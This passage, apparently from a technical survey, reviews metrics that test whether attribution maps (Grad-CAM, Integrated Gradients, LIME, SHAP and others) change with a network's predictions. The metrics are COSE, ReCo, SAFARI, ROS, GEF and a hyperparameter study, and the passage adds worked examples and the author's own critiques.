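In 2023, Daroya and colleagues applied COSE to seven explainers on five datasets: CIFAR-10, Caltech101 (everyday objects), CUB200 (bird species), EuroSAT (satellite images) and Oxford102 (flowers). They used two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and ConvNext) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Three of the explainers are variants of ones described earlier. BlurIG is a form of Integrated Gradients that gradually blurs the photograph instead of fading it to black. Guided IG chooses its path from the baseline to the photograph pixel by pixel. GradCAM++ weights Grad-CAM's channels with second-order gradients.

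| Explainer | Overall COSE with SSIM | Overall COSE with Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% | 77.84% |
| BlurIG | 63.23% | 62.91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% | 59.60% |
| LIME | 60.11% | 66.88% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% | 58.65% |
| Guided IG | 54.73% | 56.03% |
| GradCAM++ | 54.59% | 56.41% |

Grad-CAM ranked first overall and in 13 of the 20 dataset-network combinations. It led BlurIG by only 1.4 percentage points with SSIM, but with Spearman correlation it led the next explainer, LIME, by 11 points. The choice of similarity measure therefore affected the middle of the ranking and the size of the lead, but not which explainer ranked first.

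The choice of network often affects the score more than the choice of explainer. On satellite images, Integrated Gradients scored 46% with ResNet50 and 68% with ViT-B/16, a larger gap than that between the best and worst explainers overall. All seven explainers scored higher on average with transformers. Daroya and colleagues suggest this is because a transformer relates all parts of an image to one another, while a convolutional network works with small neighbourhoods, but they did not test this.

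Grad-CAM did worst on CUB200, where the classes are similar species of bird. Daroya and colleagues attribute this to the large, smooth blobs in Grad-CAM's heatmaps, which cannot show the small details that separate one species from another. This may not be the whole explanation, because the result varies by network. Grad-CAM averaged 58% on the birds, against 61% for Integrated Gradients, but most of that gap comes from ResNet50, where Grad-CAM scored 44% and Integrated Gradients 60%. Across the other three networks, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead.

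In their supplement, Daroya and colleagues check more directly whether the maps change with the predictions. When a network classifies transformed images accurately, it mostly keeps the original class, so the maps before and after the transformation should be more alike. The correlation between accuracy and map similarity was 0.33 for LIME and 0.22 for Grad-CAM. For the other five explainers it was close to zero or negative, down to −0.31 for Guided IG. Even the positive correlations are weak, and differences between datasets and networks may partly explain them.

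### What an explainer that ignores the class would score

The calculations in this part are original. Suppose an explainer's maps have the same average similarity s whether or not the predicted class changed. Then K = s and C = 1 − s, and

COSE = 2s(1 − s)

This is at most 50%, when s is 0.5. A constant map has an s of 1 and unrelated random maps have an s near 0, so both score about 0. But an explainer whose maps differ moderately after any change can reach 50% without responding to the class. The published averages, from 55% to 65%, should therefore be compared with 50% rather than 0.

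A COSE score above 50% requires maps to be more similar when the class stays the same than when it changes. COSE is a harmonic mean, which is never larger than the ordinary average, so the gap in similarity must be at least 2 × COSE − 1. The overall scores imply a gap of at least 0.29 for Grad-CAM and 0.09 for GradCAM++.

An explainer can score below 50% on COSE even if its explanations change more when the predicted class changes. For example, if the similarity between explanations is 0.95 when the class stays the same and 0.75 when it changes, COSE is only 40%. Of the 140 published scores, each for one combination of explainer, network and dataset, 13 are below 50%, and ten of these involve ResNet50. Some of these explainers may respond to the class, but too weakly to score well on COSE.

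The checkpoints complicate the reference point because they count towards C but not K. An early checkpoint has very different weights from the finished network, so its maps may look different whatever class it predicts. In an example from the supplement, the Integrated Gradients map differed from the final one by 0.82 before training and by 0.47 to 0.49 at checkpoints 10% to 30% of the way through it.

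Suppose an explainer's maps have a similarity of 0.7 after any transformation and 0.2 between a checkpoint and the finished network, whether or not the predicted class changes. If checkpoints supply half of the class changes, C is the average of the dissimilarities 0.3 and 0.8, or 0.55, and COSE is 62%. That is higher than five of the seven published averages, even though the maps don't depend on the predicted class. Comparing checkpoints that already predict the final class, and counting those pairs towards K, would reduce this problem.

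The strength of the transformation can have a similar effect. According to the main text of the COSE paper, stronger transformations, such as larger changes in brightness or contrast, make maps less similar, although the related figure's caption states the opposite. Stronger transformations are also more likely to change the predicted class. An explainer that reacted only to the pixels could therefore produce less similar maps for pairs with different predicted classes, and score above 50%. Comparing pairs with the same kind and strength of transformation would separate the effect of the class change from that of the transformation.

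### ReCo: retraining the network instead of changing the image

ReCo (relative consistency), which Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Your Explanation?*, introduced, keeps the image fixed and changes the network. It works as follows:

- Divide the data into k parts and train k networks, each without one of the parts. The experiments used five.
- For each image, take the map from the network that did not train on it and compare it with the maps from the others. The distance between two maps is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is their Spearman correlation.
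- If both networks classify the image correctly, put the distance in a set called S⁼. If only one does, put it in a set called S^≠. If neither does, discard it.
- Find the threshold that best separates the two sets, with the distances in S⁼ below it and those in S^≠ above it.

The score is

ReCo = max over thresholds of (TPR + TNR − 1)

where TPR is the fraction of S⁼ below the threshold and TNR is the fraction of S^≠ above it. If the best threshold has 80% of S⁼ below it and 70% of S^≠ above it, ReCo is 0.5. Perfect separation gives 1. An explainer whose distances don't depend on whether both networks are right scores about 0, so ReCo does not have COSE's problem of a high score for ignoring the class.

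These are the standard definitions of TPR and TNR, which fit the paper's description of ReCo as a balanced accuracy. The printed formulas instead divide by the number of all distances below or above the threshold, not by the sizes of the two sets. Suppose S⁼ has 90 distances and S^≠ has 10, thoroughly mixed, and the largest belongs to S^≠. With a threshold just below that distance, the printed version gives about 0.9 and the standard version 0.1. Some published scores are as low as 0.09, which suggests that the experiments used the standard version.

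A companion score, MeGe (mean generalizability), uses only S⁼. It is high when networks trained on slightly different data have similar maps for images that both networks classify correctly. Unlike ReCo, MeGe does not test whether maps differ more when the predictions differ.

Fel and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. Both groups were about 78% accurate.

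| Explainer | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz | MeGe, ResNet-18 | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Input times gradient | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

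Both scores rose for every explainer except GradCAM++. SmoothGrad went from one of the worst ReCo scores to the best, so an explainer that scores poorly on one kind of network can score well on another. But the 1-Lipschitz networks also had only three convolutional layers, far fewer than ResNet-18, so the higher scores may be due to the Lipschitz constraint, the simpler architecture, or both.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE scored highest on both metrics, with a ReCo of 0.59 and a MeGe of 0.66. Integrated Gradients had a MeGe of 0.58 but a ReCo of only 0.16. Fel and colleagues suspect that multiplying by the image inflates MeGe for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, because two maps of the same image then share its dark areas. The results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, support this. Input times gradient differs from the plain gradient only by that multiplication,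 but its MeGe was 0.90, compared with 0.30 for the plain gradient.

To check the scores, Fel and colleagues damaged networks by adding noise to the weights in up to 30% of their layers or by training them with up to 30% wrong labels. ReCo and MeGe fell as the damage increased, while a fidelity measure, the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues, hardly changed. Fel and colleagues see this as a success for the new scores. It also means that a low ReCo may be caused by the network rather than the explainer. If five badly trained networks classify a crow for five different reasons, a correct explainer should return five different maps.

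Good networks can also cause this problem if one recognises the crow by its beak and another by the branch, as in the earlier example. The absolute value in the distance has the opposite effect. Two maps that rank the regions in exactly opposite orders have a ρ of −1 and a distance of 0, the same as identical maps.

ReCo requires the training data, the training procedure and enough computing power to train several networks, so it is not a black-box metric. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, studied the related question of how much explanations vary with the randomness in training. They found no single method that handles this variation fully, and they recommend correlations for comparing designs and box plots for examining individual models.

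### Inputs with the same explanation should have the same prediction

COSE and ReCo group pairs by prediction and then compare the maps. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, do the reverse. They take inputs with the same explanation and ask how often the model predicts the same class for them. For an input x with explanation e(x), their score is

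m(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

where f is the predicted class and x′ is another input drawn from the data on which people will use the model. They call this consistency as well.

If inputs with the same explanation always have the same class, then inputs with different classes always have different explanations. The score therefore tests whether the explanation changes when the class changes, but not whether it stays the same when the class stays the same. An explainer that returned a different explanation for every input would get a perfect score, however erratic it was.

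A second score, sufficiency, applies to explanations that are rules. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model classified one landscape as savannah, every other landscape with a zebra should also get that label, even if the explainer gives a different reason there. A heatmap rarely specifies which other images it applies to, so Dasgupta and colleagues consider only the first score for feature attributions. *DISCRET* (2024), a study of explanations for estimates of medical and other treatment effects, likewise reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

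Some explainers' consistency scores follow from how they work. SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same values must have the same output, and SHAP is perfectly consistent. The proof uses only the sum, so shuffling the values among the features in the same way for every input would not change the result. With several classes, the sum determines only the score of the class that SHAP is explaining, so two photographs could have identical values even though one set explains "crow" and the other "cat".

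The plain gradient is not perfectly consistent. For the earlier model f = 2x₁ + x₂, it is (2, 1) at every input, whether the output is above or below a threshold for "yes". LIME can also fail, because inputs with the same simplified representation get the same explanation but may have different predictions.

If an explainer's workings are unknown, the score has to be estimated from a sample of inputs. For each input, the estimator calculates what fraction of the other inputs with the same explanation also have the same predicted class. If five images share an explanation, and the model classifies four as birds and one as a cat, each bird gets 3/4 and the cat gets 0, for an average of 0.6. An input whose explanation appears only once gets 0, because there is nothing to compare it with.

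The estimate is far too low when explanations are seldom repeated. Dasgupta and colleagues tested an explainer that highlighted every word of a film review. Each review had a unique explanation, so the true score was 1 but the estimate was 0. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and a true score of 1, the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. They also proved that no estimator can solve the problem when every explanation is different, because two explainers can then agree on any finite sample even though one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5.

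Heatmaps of photographs are almost never identical, so applying this test to them requires treating similar maps as the same. The score can depend greatly on how explanations are grouped, as results with SHAP on six tabular datasets show. With exact SHAP values, the estimates were between 0 and 0.03, although the theoretical score is 1. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 for Adult, a set of census records, but left it at 0 for a chess dataset. Using only the sign of each value gave 0.68 for Adult and 0.33 for chess.

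These figures also need a baseline, because an explainer that gives every input the same explanation does not score 0. If a model predicts "no" for three quarters of the inputs, that explainer scores about 0.63, the probability that two random inputs have the same prediction (0.75² + 0.25²). A rounded SHAP score of 0.68 could be little better than that.

The score also depends on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult records into two groups with different proportions of high earners, a rule-based explainer called Anchors was the most consistent in one group and SHAP was the most consistent in the other. An explainer that scored well at one hospital or bank would therefore need to be tested again at another.

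### SAFARI: searching for the worst failures

An average can hide rare but serious failures. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) searches for these failures among copies of an image with a small amount of added noise. A failure is a copy that keeps the predicted class but has a very different map, or one that changes the class but keeps almost the same map. Two maps count as different if their Pearson correlation is below 0.4 and as the same if it is above 0.6. Values in between are undecided.

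The search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 noisy copies. In each round, it favours the copies whose maps come closest to the target failure, mixes pixels from pairs of them and adds a few random changes. It runs for up to 500 rounds and gives lower priority to copies that don't meet the condition on the class. Small noise rarely changes the class, so when the failure requires a changed class, the search first looks for misclassified copies and starts comparing maps only when more than half of the copies have a new class. The algorithm is black-box, but it takes a long time to run with slow explainers such as LIME.

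Huang and colleagues ran the search on 20 ImageNet photographs with Wide ResNet-50-2, a convolutional network. The first column of figures should be high and the second low.

| Explainer | Lowest similarity found with the same class | Highest similarity found with a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.159 | 0.463 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.515 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.233 | 0.944 |
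| FullGrad | 0.315 | 0.799 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.126 | 0.957 |

FullGrad combines gradient maps from all layers, and Extremal Perturbations looks for the region that most strongly triggers an output. On average, the search found clear failures of "same class, same map" for all five explainers. It found clear failures of "new class, new map" for three, while input times gradient and Integrated Gradients fell in the undecided range. No explainer was best on both criteria.

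Grad-CAM's 0.944 is compatible with its first place in COSE because COSE averages over ordinary changes and checkpoints, while SAFARI reports the worst case under deliberately chosen noise. Grad-CAM's result also varies with the network. On CIFAR-10, the highest similarity between its explanations before and after a class change was 0.86 for VGG16 but 0.21 for DLA, another convolutional network.

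Both tests also depend on the similarity measure. Daroya and colleagues chose SSIM because it is based on human perception, but Huang and colleagues judged from a few examples that SSIM reflected visible differences between maps worst and the Pearson correlation best. These examples are too few to settle which measure is better, but they are a reason to report COSE with a correlation as well.

On MNIST, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift kept their maps most stable when the predicted class stayed the same. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reference image that both methods use, which smooths out abrupt changes in the gradient. They suspect this smoothing also makes it easier to find images with a new predicted class and an unchanged map. COSE's harmonic mean is meant to capture this trade-off.

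LIME failed both parts of the test. On MNIST, with 200 samples per map, the similarity between maps fell to almost 0 in the worst case when the predicted class stayed the same, and reached 0.94 when it changed. This was partly because noise changes the superpixel boundaries. With the boundaries fixed, the lowest same-class similarity rose to 0.36 on MNIST and 0.35 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. It stayed near 0 on CIFAR-10, but same-class failures became far rarer. Fixing the boundaries did little to prevent similar maps when the class changed.

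SAFARI also estimates how common the failures are, which random sampling cannot do efficiently when they are extremely rare. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, five steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of 1 in 100,000. In one MNIST test, this method needed 27,500 samples, whereas random sampling would have needed about a trillion for the same precision.

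The probability that the class changes while the map stays the same depends partly on how likely the class is to change at all. In the MNIST experiment on training methods, the average natural logarithm of this joint probability was −31.5 for the ordinary network, while the average for a class change alone was −24.3. Most of the rarity therefore comes from the network's resistance to noise. Judging the explainer would require the fraction of class changes that leave the map unchanged.

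Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, improved results on both parts of the rule. On CelebA, it raised the lowest similarity between explanations when the predicted class stayed the same from 0.08 to 0.55. On MNIST, it reduced the highest similarity when the class changed from 0.93 to 0.59. However, it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 70%. Like the ReCo results for 1-Lipschitz networks, these results suggest that poor scores are often due to abrupt changes in the network's output.

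### What a class label leaves out

The predicted class shows only which score is highest. If blurring a photograph lowers a network's confidence in "crow" from 0.95 to 0.55, the label is still "crow", so COSE penalises the explainer for changing its map even though the network has become much less confident. If slightly more blur lowers the confidence from 0.51 to 0.49 and "raven" becomes the predicted class, COSE rewards a large change in the map even though the output has barely changed.

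A correct explainer can fail in the second situation. For example, if the earlier four-feature linear model predicts "yes" when its output is above 0.5, a small reduction in x₁ that lowers the output from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction to "no". But input times gradient changes by only 0.02 for x₁ and not at all for the other features. Both maps are correct, but they are nearly identical, so this pair adds almost nothing to C.

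Using confidence avoids such jumps. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) applies rotations, shifts and colour changes much like COSE's, but limits their strength so that the probability of the class falls by 0.1 on average. It also divides the score for the maps by a corresponding score for the probabilities, so that explainers are not penalised just because the network's confidence fell. Labels still have advantages, because some online services return nothing else, and a user who acts on the label may care most about whether the explanation changes when the label does.

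The expectation that a new class needs a new map can also fail because two classes may depend on the same region. If a network distinguishes crows from ravens by the thickness of the beak, the correct map highlights the beak for both, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it looks like.

An original example shows how this can lower a correct explainer's score. The score for "crow" is 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂, and the score for "raven" is its negative. At the input (1, 1), the model predicts "crow", and input times gradient gives (0.6, 0.2). At (−1, 1), it predicts "raven", and the map for "raven" is (0.6, −0.2). The maps differ only in the sign of the less important feature. If the explainer displays absolute values, as many heatmaps do, the two maps are identical and this pair adds nothing to C.

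*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that fidelity measures such as insertion and deletion test the influence of individual features but not whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one. COSE only partly tests this, because it rewards any difference between two maps, even if the difference is unrelated to what separates the classes or arises because the explainer encodes the class in its map.

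The weak results on CUB200 therefore have two possible explanations. Grad-CAM's maps may be too coarse to show that the network used a different detail, as Daroya and colleagues believe. Or the networks may have used the same part of the bird for both species, in which case the maps should not have changed. COSE is low in both cases. Bird images with known differences between species, such as computer-generated ones that vary only the beak or only the wing, would help distinguish the two.

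## Metrics that compare how far the prediction and the explanation move

Tests based on the predicted class miss changes in confidence that leave the class the same. A finer test measures how far some change moves the network's output and how far it moves the attribution map, then checks whether large distances in one go with large distances in the other. SenC also records both kinds of change, but uses them to rank features. The methods below compare the distances directly, so they work without identifying which feature was responsible.

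### Relative output stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected to robustness measures that divide the change in an explanation by the change in the input, because these measures assume that a network processes similar inputs in similar ways. In a toy example, they trained a small network on points arranged in circles and added slight noise to some test points. Every noisy copy kept its predicted class, but some produced internal activations that resembled those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour changes, even if the inputs look the same.

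Relative output stability (ROS) therefore divides by the change in the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before it converts them to probabilities:

ROS = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max( ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε )

Here h(x) is the list of logits, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The outer maximum is over noisy copies x′ that keep the predicted class. The numerator divides each feature's change in attribution by its original attribution, which makes explainers with different scales comparable. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explainer.

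Two related metrics use the same numerator as ROS. Relative input stability divides it by the relative change in the input, and relative representation stability divides it by the relative change in the network's activations. Agarwal and colleagues intended ROS for networks whose internals are inaccessible, but it still requires logits, which many online services do not return. Logits cannot be recovered from probabilities alone, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

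An invented example shows how the denominator affects the ratio. An explainer assigns 0.50 to the crow's head, 0.40 to its wing and 0.10 to the branch. For a noisy copy of the photograph, it assigns 0.40, 0.40 and 0.11. The relative changes are −20%, 0 and 10%, and their combined size is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. If the logits for "crow" and "raven" move from (4.0, 1.0) to (3.6, 1.3), the distance between them is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.45. Suppose a second copy has the same amount of noise and the same new map, but its logits move only to (3.96, 1.03). The distance is now 0.05 and the ratio is 4.5. The local Lipschitz estimate would be the same for both copies, because the inputs and maps moved equally far. ROS takes the ratio from the second copy, where the map moved without a matching change in the output.

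Because the numerator uses relative change, the formula can give too much weight to small attributions. If the branch's attribution had risen from 0.001 to 0.011, its relative change would be 10, far outweighing the changes for the head and the wing, although few viewers would notice the difference on a heatmap. The numerator is also undefined when an attribution is zero, and Grad-CAM's maps often contain zeros.

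ROS divides by the absolute distance between logits, while its two companion measures divide by a relative change. Doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles the logits but leaves the predicted class the same. Gradient-based attributions for the logits also double, so their relative changes stay the same, but the distance between logits doubles and ROS falls by half. ROS is therefore better suited to comparing explainers on one network than to comparing networks.

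Agarwal and colleagues also proved upper bounds that link the three measures. Up to scaling factors, input instability cannot exceed representation instability times the Lipschitz constant of the network's early layers, and representation instability cannot exceed ROS times the constant of the later layers. If a network's output can't change much faster than its input, an explanation that moves little relative to the output also moves little relative to the input. The converse does not follow, so a good score on an ordinary robustness measure doesn't guarantee a good ROS score. In their tests, the first bound was on average 233% higher than the measured value. They call this tight, but a bound more than three times the measured value is of little use for predicting it.

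The experiments used three tabular datasets: 1,000 clients of a German bank, 18,876 defendants released on bail in the United States, and 48,842 census records. For each dataset, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network, drew 100 test cases and made 50 noisy copies of each. They compared the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, with random attributions as a control. No explainer was completely stable. On the neural networks, SmoothGrad was the most stable by both ROS and relative representation stability, and it beat the others by 12.7% on average.

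All the explainers had lower median instability relative to the input than relative to the activations or the logits. This difference means little, because the same amount of noise produces denominators of different sizes in the three measures. The ranking of the explainers within each measure is more informative.

### Why a low ratio is not enough

SmoothGrad's first place would also be expected because ROS rewards maps that change little. A constant map has a numerator of zero and therefore a perfect ROS, however much the logits change, so ROS does not penalise unresponsive maps. The experiment could not show this because it had no constant control, and its random control could only test whether ROS penalises erratic maps.

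ROS thus tests only one of the two claims in the Prediction Assumption, that similar decisions have similar explanations. Restricting the copies to those with the same predicted class narrows the test further. In the earlier example of the bank with an income threshold, ROS would leave out the pair of applicants on either side of the threshold if the bank approved only the richer one. It would therefore not penalize an explainer that rightly changed its map between them, but it would also fail to detect one that wrongly kept the same map. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) groups ROS with stability metrics, which describes it better than calling it a consistency metric. ROS takes the output into account, as consistency metrics do, but a map that never responds to the output can still get the best score.

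A correlation over many changes would test both claims. In the following original example, two explainers face the same four altered photographs.

| Distance between outputs | Relative change in map, explainer A | Relative change in map, explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The ratio for explainer A is always 0.5. Explainer B's highest ratio is 0.4, so B scores better on a measure that reports the worst ratio. But B's map changes least when the output changes most. The Spearman correlation between the two distances is 1 for A and −1 for B, so ranking by correlation puts A first.

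Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a way to locate such disagreements by breaking a faithfulness test down into its comparisons, the rule for judging each comparison and the rule for combining the results. Most of the tests they consider take an average, while some take a correlation. In the example, the two scores use identical comparisons, so the reversal comes entirely from the rules for judging and combining them. Two papers can therefore both report comparing changes in outputs with changes in explanations and still recommend different explainers.

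A correlation also loses information, because it ignores the overall size of the changes. If explainer A's changes were all a hundred times smaller, its correlation would still be 1, although its maps would look almost constant. Reporting the average size of the changes beside the correlation would show this.

### Generalised Explanation Faithfulness

Both the ratio and the correlation depend on how distance is measured. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, argue that existing tests overlook the geometry that a network learns and the non-linearity of models and explainers. Their alternative, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), uses differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to account for these when scoring how well an explanation aligns with its model.

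GEF was developed partly for a practical reason. The final report of *Explaining4.0*, the University of Potsdam research project that produced GEF, describes how metrics contradict one another, so that the plain gradient can rank first under one and last under another. GEF is meant to combine robustness, sensitivity and faithfulness in one framework, and to correct two simplifications in existing tests, namely linearisation and the assumption that a perturbation always has the same effect.

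The model f = x² illustrates both (this example and the next are original, not GEF's). At x = 1 the slope is 2, so a linear approximation predicts that raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, close to the actual 0.21. For an increase of 1 in x, it predicts a rise of 2, but the output rises by 3. A step of 0.1 adds 0.21 to the output at x = 1 and 2.01 at x = 10. Under a test that treats equal input steps as equally severe, the explanation should change by a similar amount at both points, even though the output changes almost ten times as much at x = 10.

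Curvature also affects the distance between two outputs. Suppose a model turns a single number x into the pair (x, x²), so all its outputs lie on a parabola. The straight-line distance between the outputs for x = −1 and x = 1 is 2, and between those for x = 0 and x = 1.5 it is about 2.70. These straight lines leave the parabola and pass through pairs the model can't produce. Measured along the curve, the distances are about 2.96 and 2.83, so the first change is now the larger one. The choice of distance could therefore raise or lower a correlation that ranks changes by size, even if the model and the explainer stay the same.

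Differential geometry provides a general way to measure such lengths. For a very small step dx, the output moves by approximately J · dx, where J is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. The squared length of the movement is

dxᵀ JᵀJ dx

where T turns columns into rows. The same step can be long at one input and short at another, because J depends on the input. Adding the lengths of many small steps gives the length of a path along the curved surface. For the parabola, J is (1, 2x), so a small step is multiplied by 1 at x = 0 and by √17, or about 4.1, at x = 2.

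Whether to use a curved distance depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who acts only on the final probability may need only the straight difference between 0.9 and 0.6, regardless of the path the model's output would take between them. A curved distance is more relevant when the aim is to find out whether an explanation follows the model's function over a whole region of inputs.

Calculating slopes throughout a large network takes a lot of computation, so the Potsdam project developed a more efficient version, Fast-GEF, to let the evaluation scale to different fields. Hedström and colleagues say that neither version needs a threshold. SAFARI does use similarity cut-offs, and changing them slightly would change the number of failures.

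Hedström and colleagues applied GEF to text, images and tables, and compared a wide range of explainers beyond attribution maps. They included methods that, like LIME, approximate a model locally with a linear one. They also included feature visualisation, which generates pictures that strongly activate part of a network, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Finally, they tested large language models as explainers of other models. One way to do this is to show the language model a list of altered inputs with the other model's outputs and ask which features mattered most.

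Comparing distances allows this breadth in principle, because it requires only a way to measure how far apart two explanations of the same type are. Much of the difficulty then lies in that measurement. If a language model explains one loan refusal with "low income" and another with "insufficient earnings", a distance based on the words would be large, while one based on the meaning would be close to zero. Attribution maps raise fewer such problems but don't avoid them, since SSIM and correlation disagree in the COSE results.

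GEF is meant to remove the need for separate, task-specific evaluations. Shanklin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so evaluators should expect several conflicting tests and justify their choice by the setting. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which lists the principal reasons for the decision. An evaluator needs to know whether those few reasons are the right ones, and a score for how a full list of attributions responds to changes may not show that. A general score such as GEF is more useful to researchers choosing between explainers before they know what the explanations will be for.

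### Thirty thousand networks with a common cause

In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) kept the photograph fixed and varied the network's hyperparameters. These are settings chosen before training, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the method for setting the initial weights and the type of activation function. With the random seed fixed, the hyperparameters determine the trained network, so they are a common cause of its prediction for the photograph and the explainer's map. If the map explains the prediction, a hyperparameter that strongly affects the prediction should also strongly affect the map.

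Testing this requires many networks, so Karimi and colleagues used an existing collection of 30,000 that Unterthiner and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All the networks have the same three-layer convolutional design with 4,970 parameters. Unterthiner and colleagues had drawn the hyperparameters independently at random, which makes it possible to separate the effect of an optimiser, for example, from the effect of settings that usually accompany it.

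To measure the effect of one optimiser on the prediction for one photograph, Karimi and colleagues compared networks trained with that optimiser to networks trained with others, and averaged over the remaining hyperparameters. They did the same for the attribution maps. Predictions and maps are lists of different lengths, so the researchers measured both with a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two lists. The distance between lists a and b is

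D(a, b) = k(a, a) − 2k(a, b) + k(b, b)

With the simplest kernel, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, D is the ordinary squared distance. The main analysis used a radial basis function kernel, which gives

D(a, b) = 2 − 2 · exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

where γ sets the scale. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and very different ones approach 2. With γ = 1, for example, the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.33 apart. Once two maps are very different, making them more so hardly increases D, so a few extreme maps cannot dominate the results. Karimi and colleagues also tried three other kernels and found that the choice made little difference to the pattern of effects.

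The explainers tested were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, with all negative attributions set to zero to make the maps comparable. A reference explainer, Identity, returns the prediction itself as the explanation, so the two always match.

The relationship between predictions and maps might differ between good and bad networks, so the researchers sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy, from the bottom fifth to the top 1%. Within each group, they correlated the effects of hyperparameters on the prediction with their effects on the map. The correlation was 1 for Identity and much lower for the four explainers. For the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, it increased with accuracy but stayed moderate even among the better networks, although the figure's caption mentions a decrease in the top 1%. Grad-CAM did worse, even though it had arguably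 passed an earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues that compared maps from trained and untrained networks.

These correlations are hard to compare between groups. Karimi and colleagues note that accurate networks make similar predictions, so the hyperparameters have less effect on the prediction in the top groups. When the predictions vary less, noise in the maps lowers the correlation more. Identity is not affected because the hyperparameters' effect on its explanation shrinks along with their effect on the prediction.

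### Separating direct from indirect influence

A correlation between the two effects does not show that the prediction influences the map. The optimiser might change both separately. Karimi and colleagues call an influence indirect if it reaches the map through the prediction and direct if it bypasses the prediction. They separated the two approximately by shuffling:

- For each photograph, correlate the hyperparameters' effects on the predictions with their effects on the maps. This gives the total influence.
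- Shuffle the predictions at random among the networks, so that a network that predicted "frog" may now be paired with another network's "ship".
- Recompute each map as an explanation of the prediction it has been given, and correlate again. What remains is the direct influence.
- Subtract the second correlation from the first. The difference is roughly the influence that passes through the prediction.

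Hypothetically, if the correlation were 0.6 before shuffling and 0.5 afterwards, only 0.1 of it would depend on the prediction, and the map would mostly reflect something else about how the network was trained. A map that depended only on the prediction would lose most of its correlation.

None of the four explainers came close to Identity on this difference, and the gap grew as the networks became more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the hyperparameters' influence on the maps was direct rather than through the prediction. Karimi and colleagues find the growing gap particularly worrying because people are most likely to deploy the most accurate networks. The result is consistent with the rising correlations for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, since their maps and predictions can respond more similarly to hyperparameters while a smaller share of that similarity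 passes through the prediction.

However, shuffling might produce a growing gap even if the explainers were no worse on accurate networks. This argument is original to this report. An explainer normally uses the prediction only to decide which class to explain. If the networks in a group spread their predictions for a photograph evenly over ten classes, a random swap changes the class for about 90% of them. If 95% predict "frog" and 5% predict "ship", a swap changes it for only 9.5% (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Most maps then stay the same after shuffling, so the subtraction gives a small number however good the explainer is. Identity avoids this problem because it returns the full list of probabilities, which differs between networks even when the top class doesn't. How much of the gap this explains depends on how much the networks in each group agreed. One could check by shuffling only between networks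 that predict different classes.

Direct influence also includes the effect of changes in the network's reasoning, because a hyperparameter affects the map through the trained weights, which contain that reasoning. If two optimisers produce networks that make the same prediction from different features, a correct explainer returns different maps, and the analysis counts the difference as direct influence. Karimi and colleagues consider such influence undesirable if the user wants to understand the prediction, but acknowledge that the user should decide which hyperparameters should not affect the map. A developer who wants to know what a network relies on may welcome a large direct influence.

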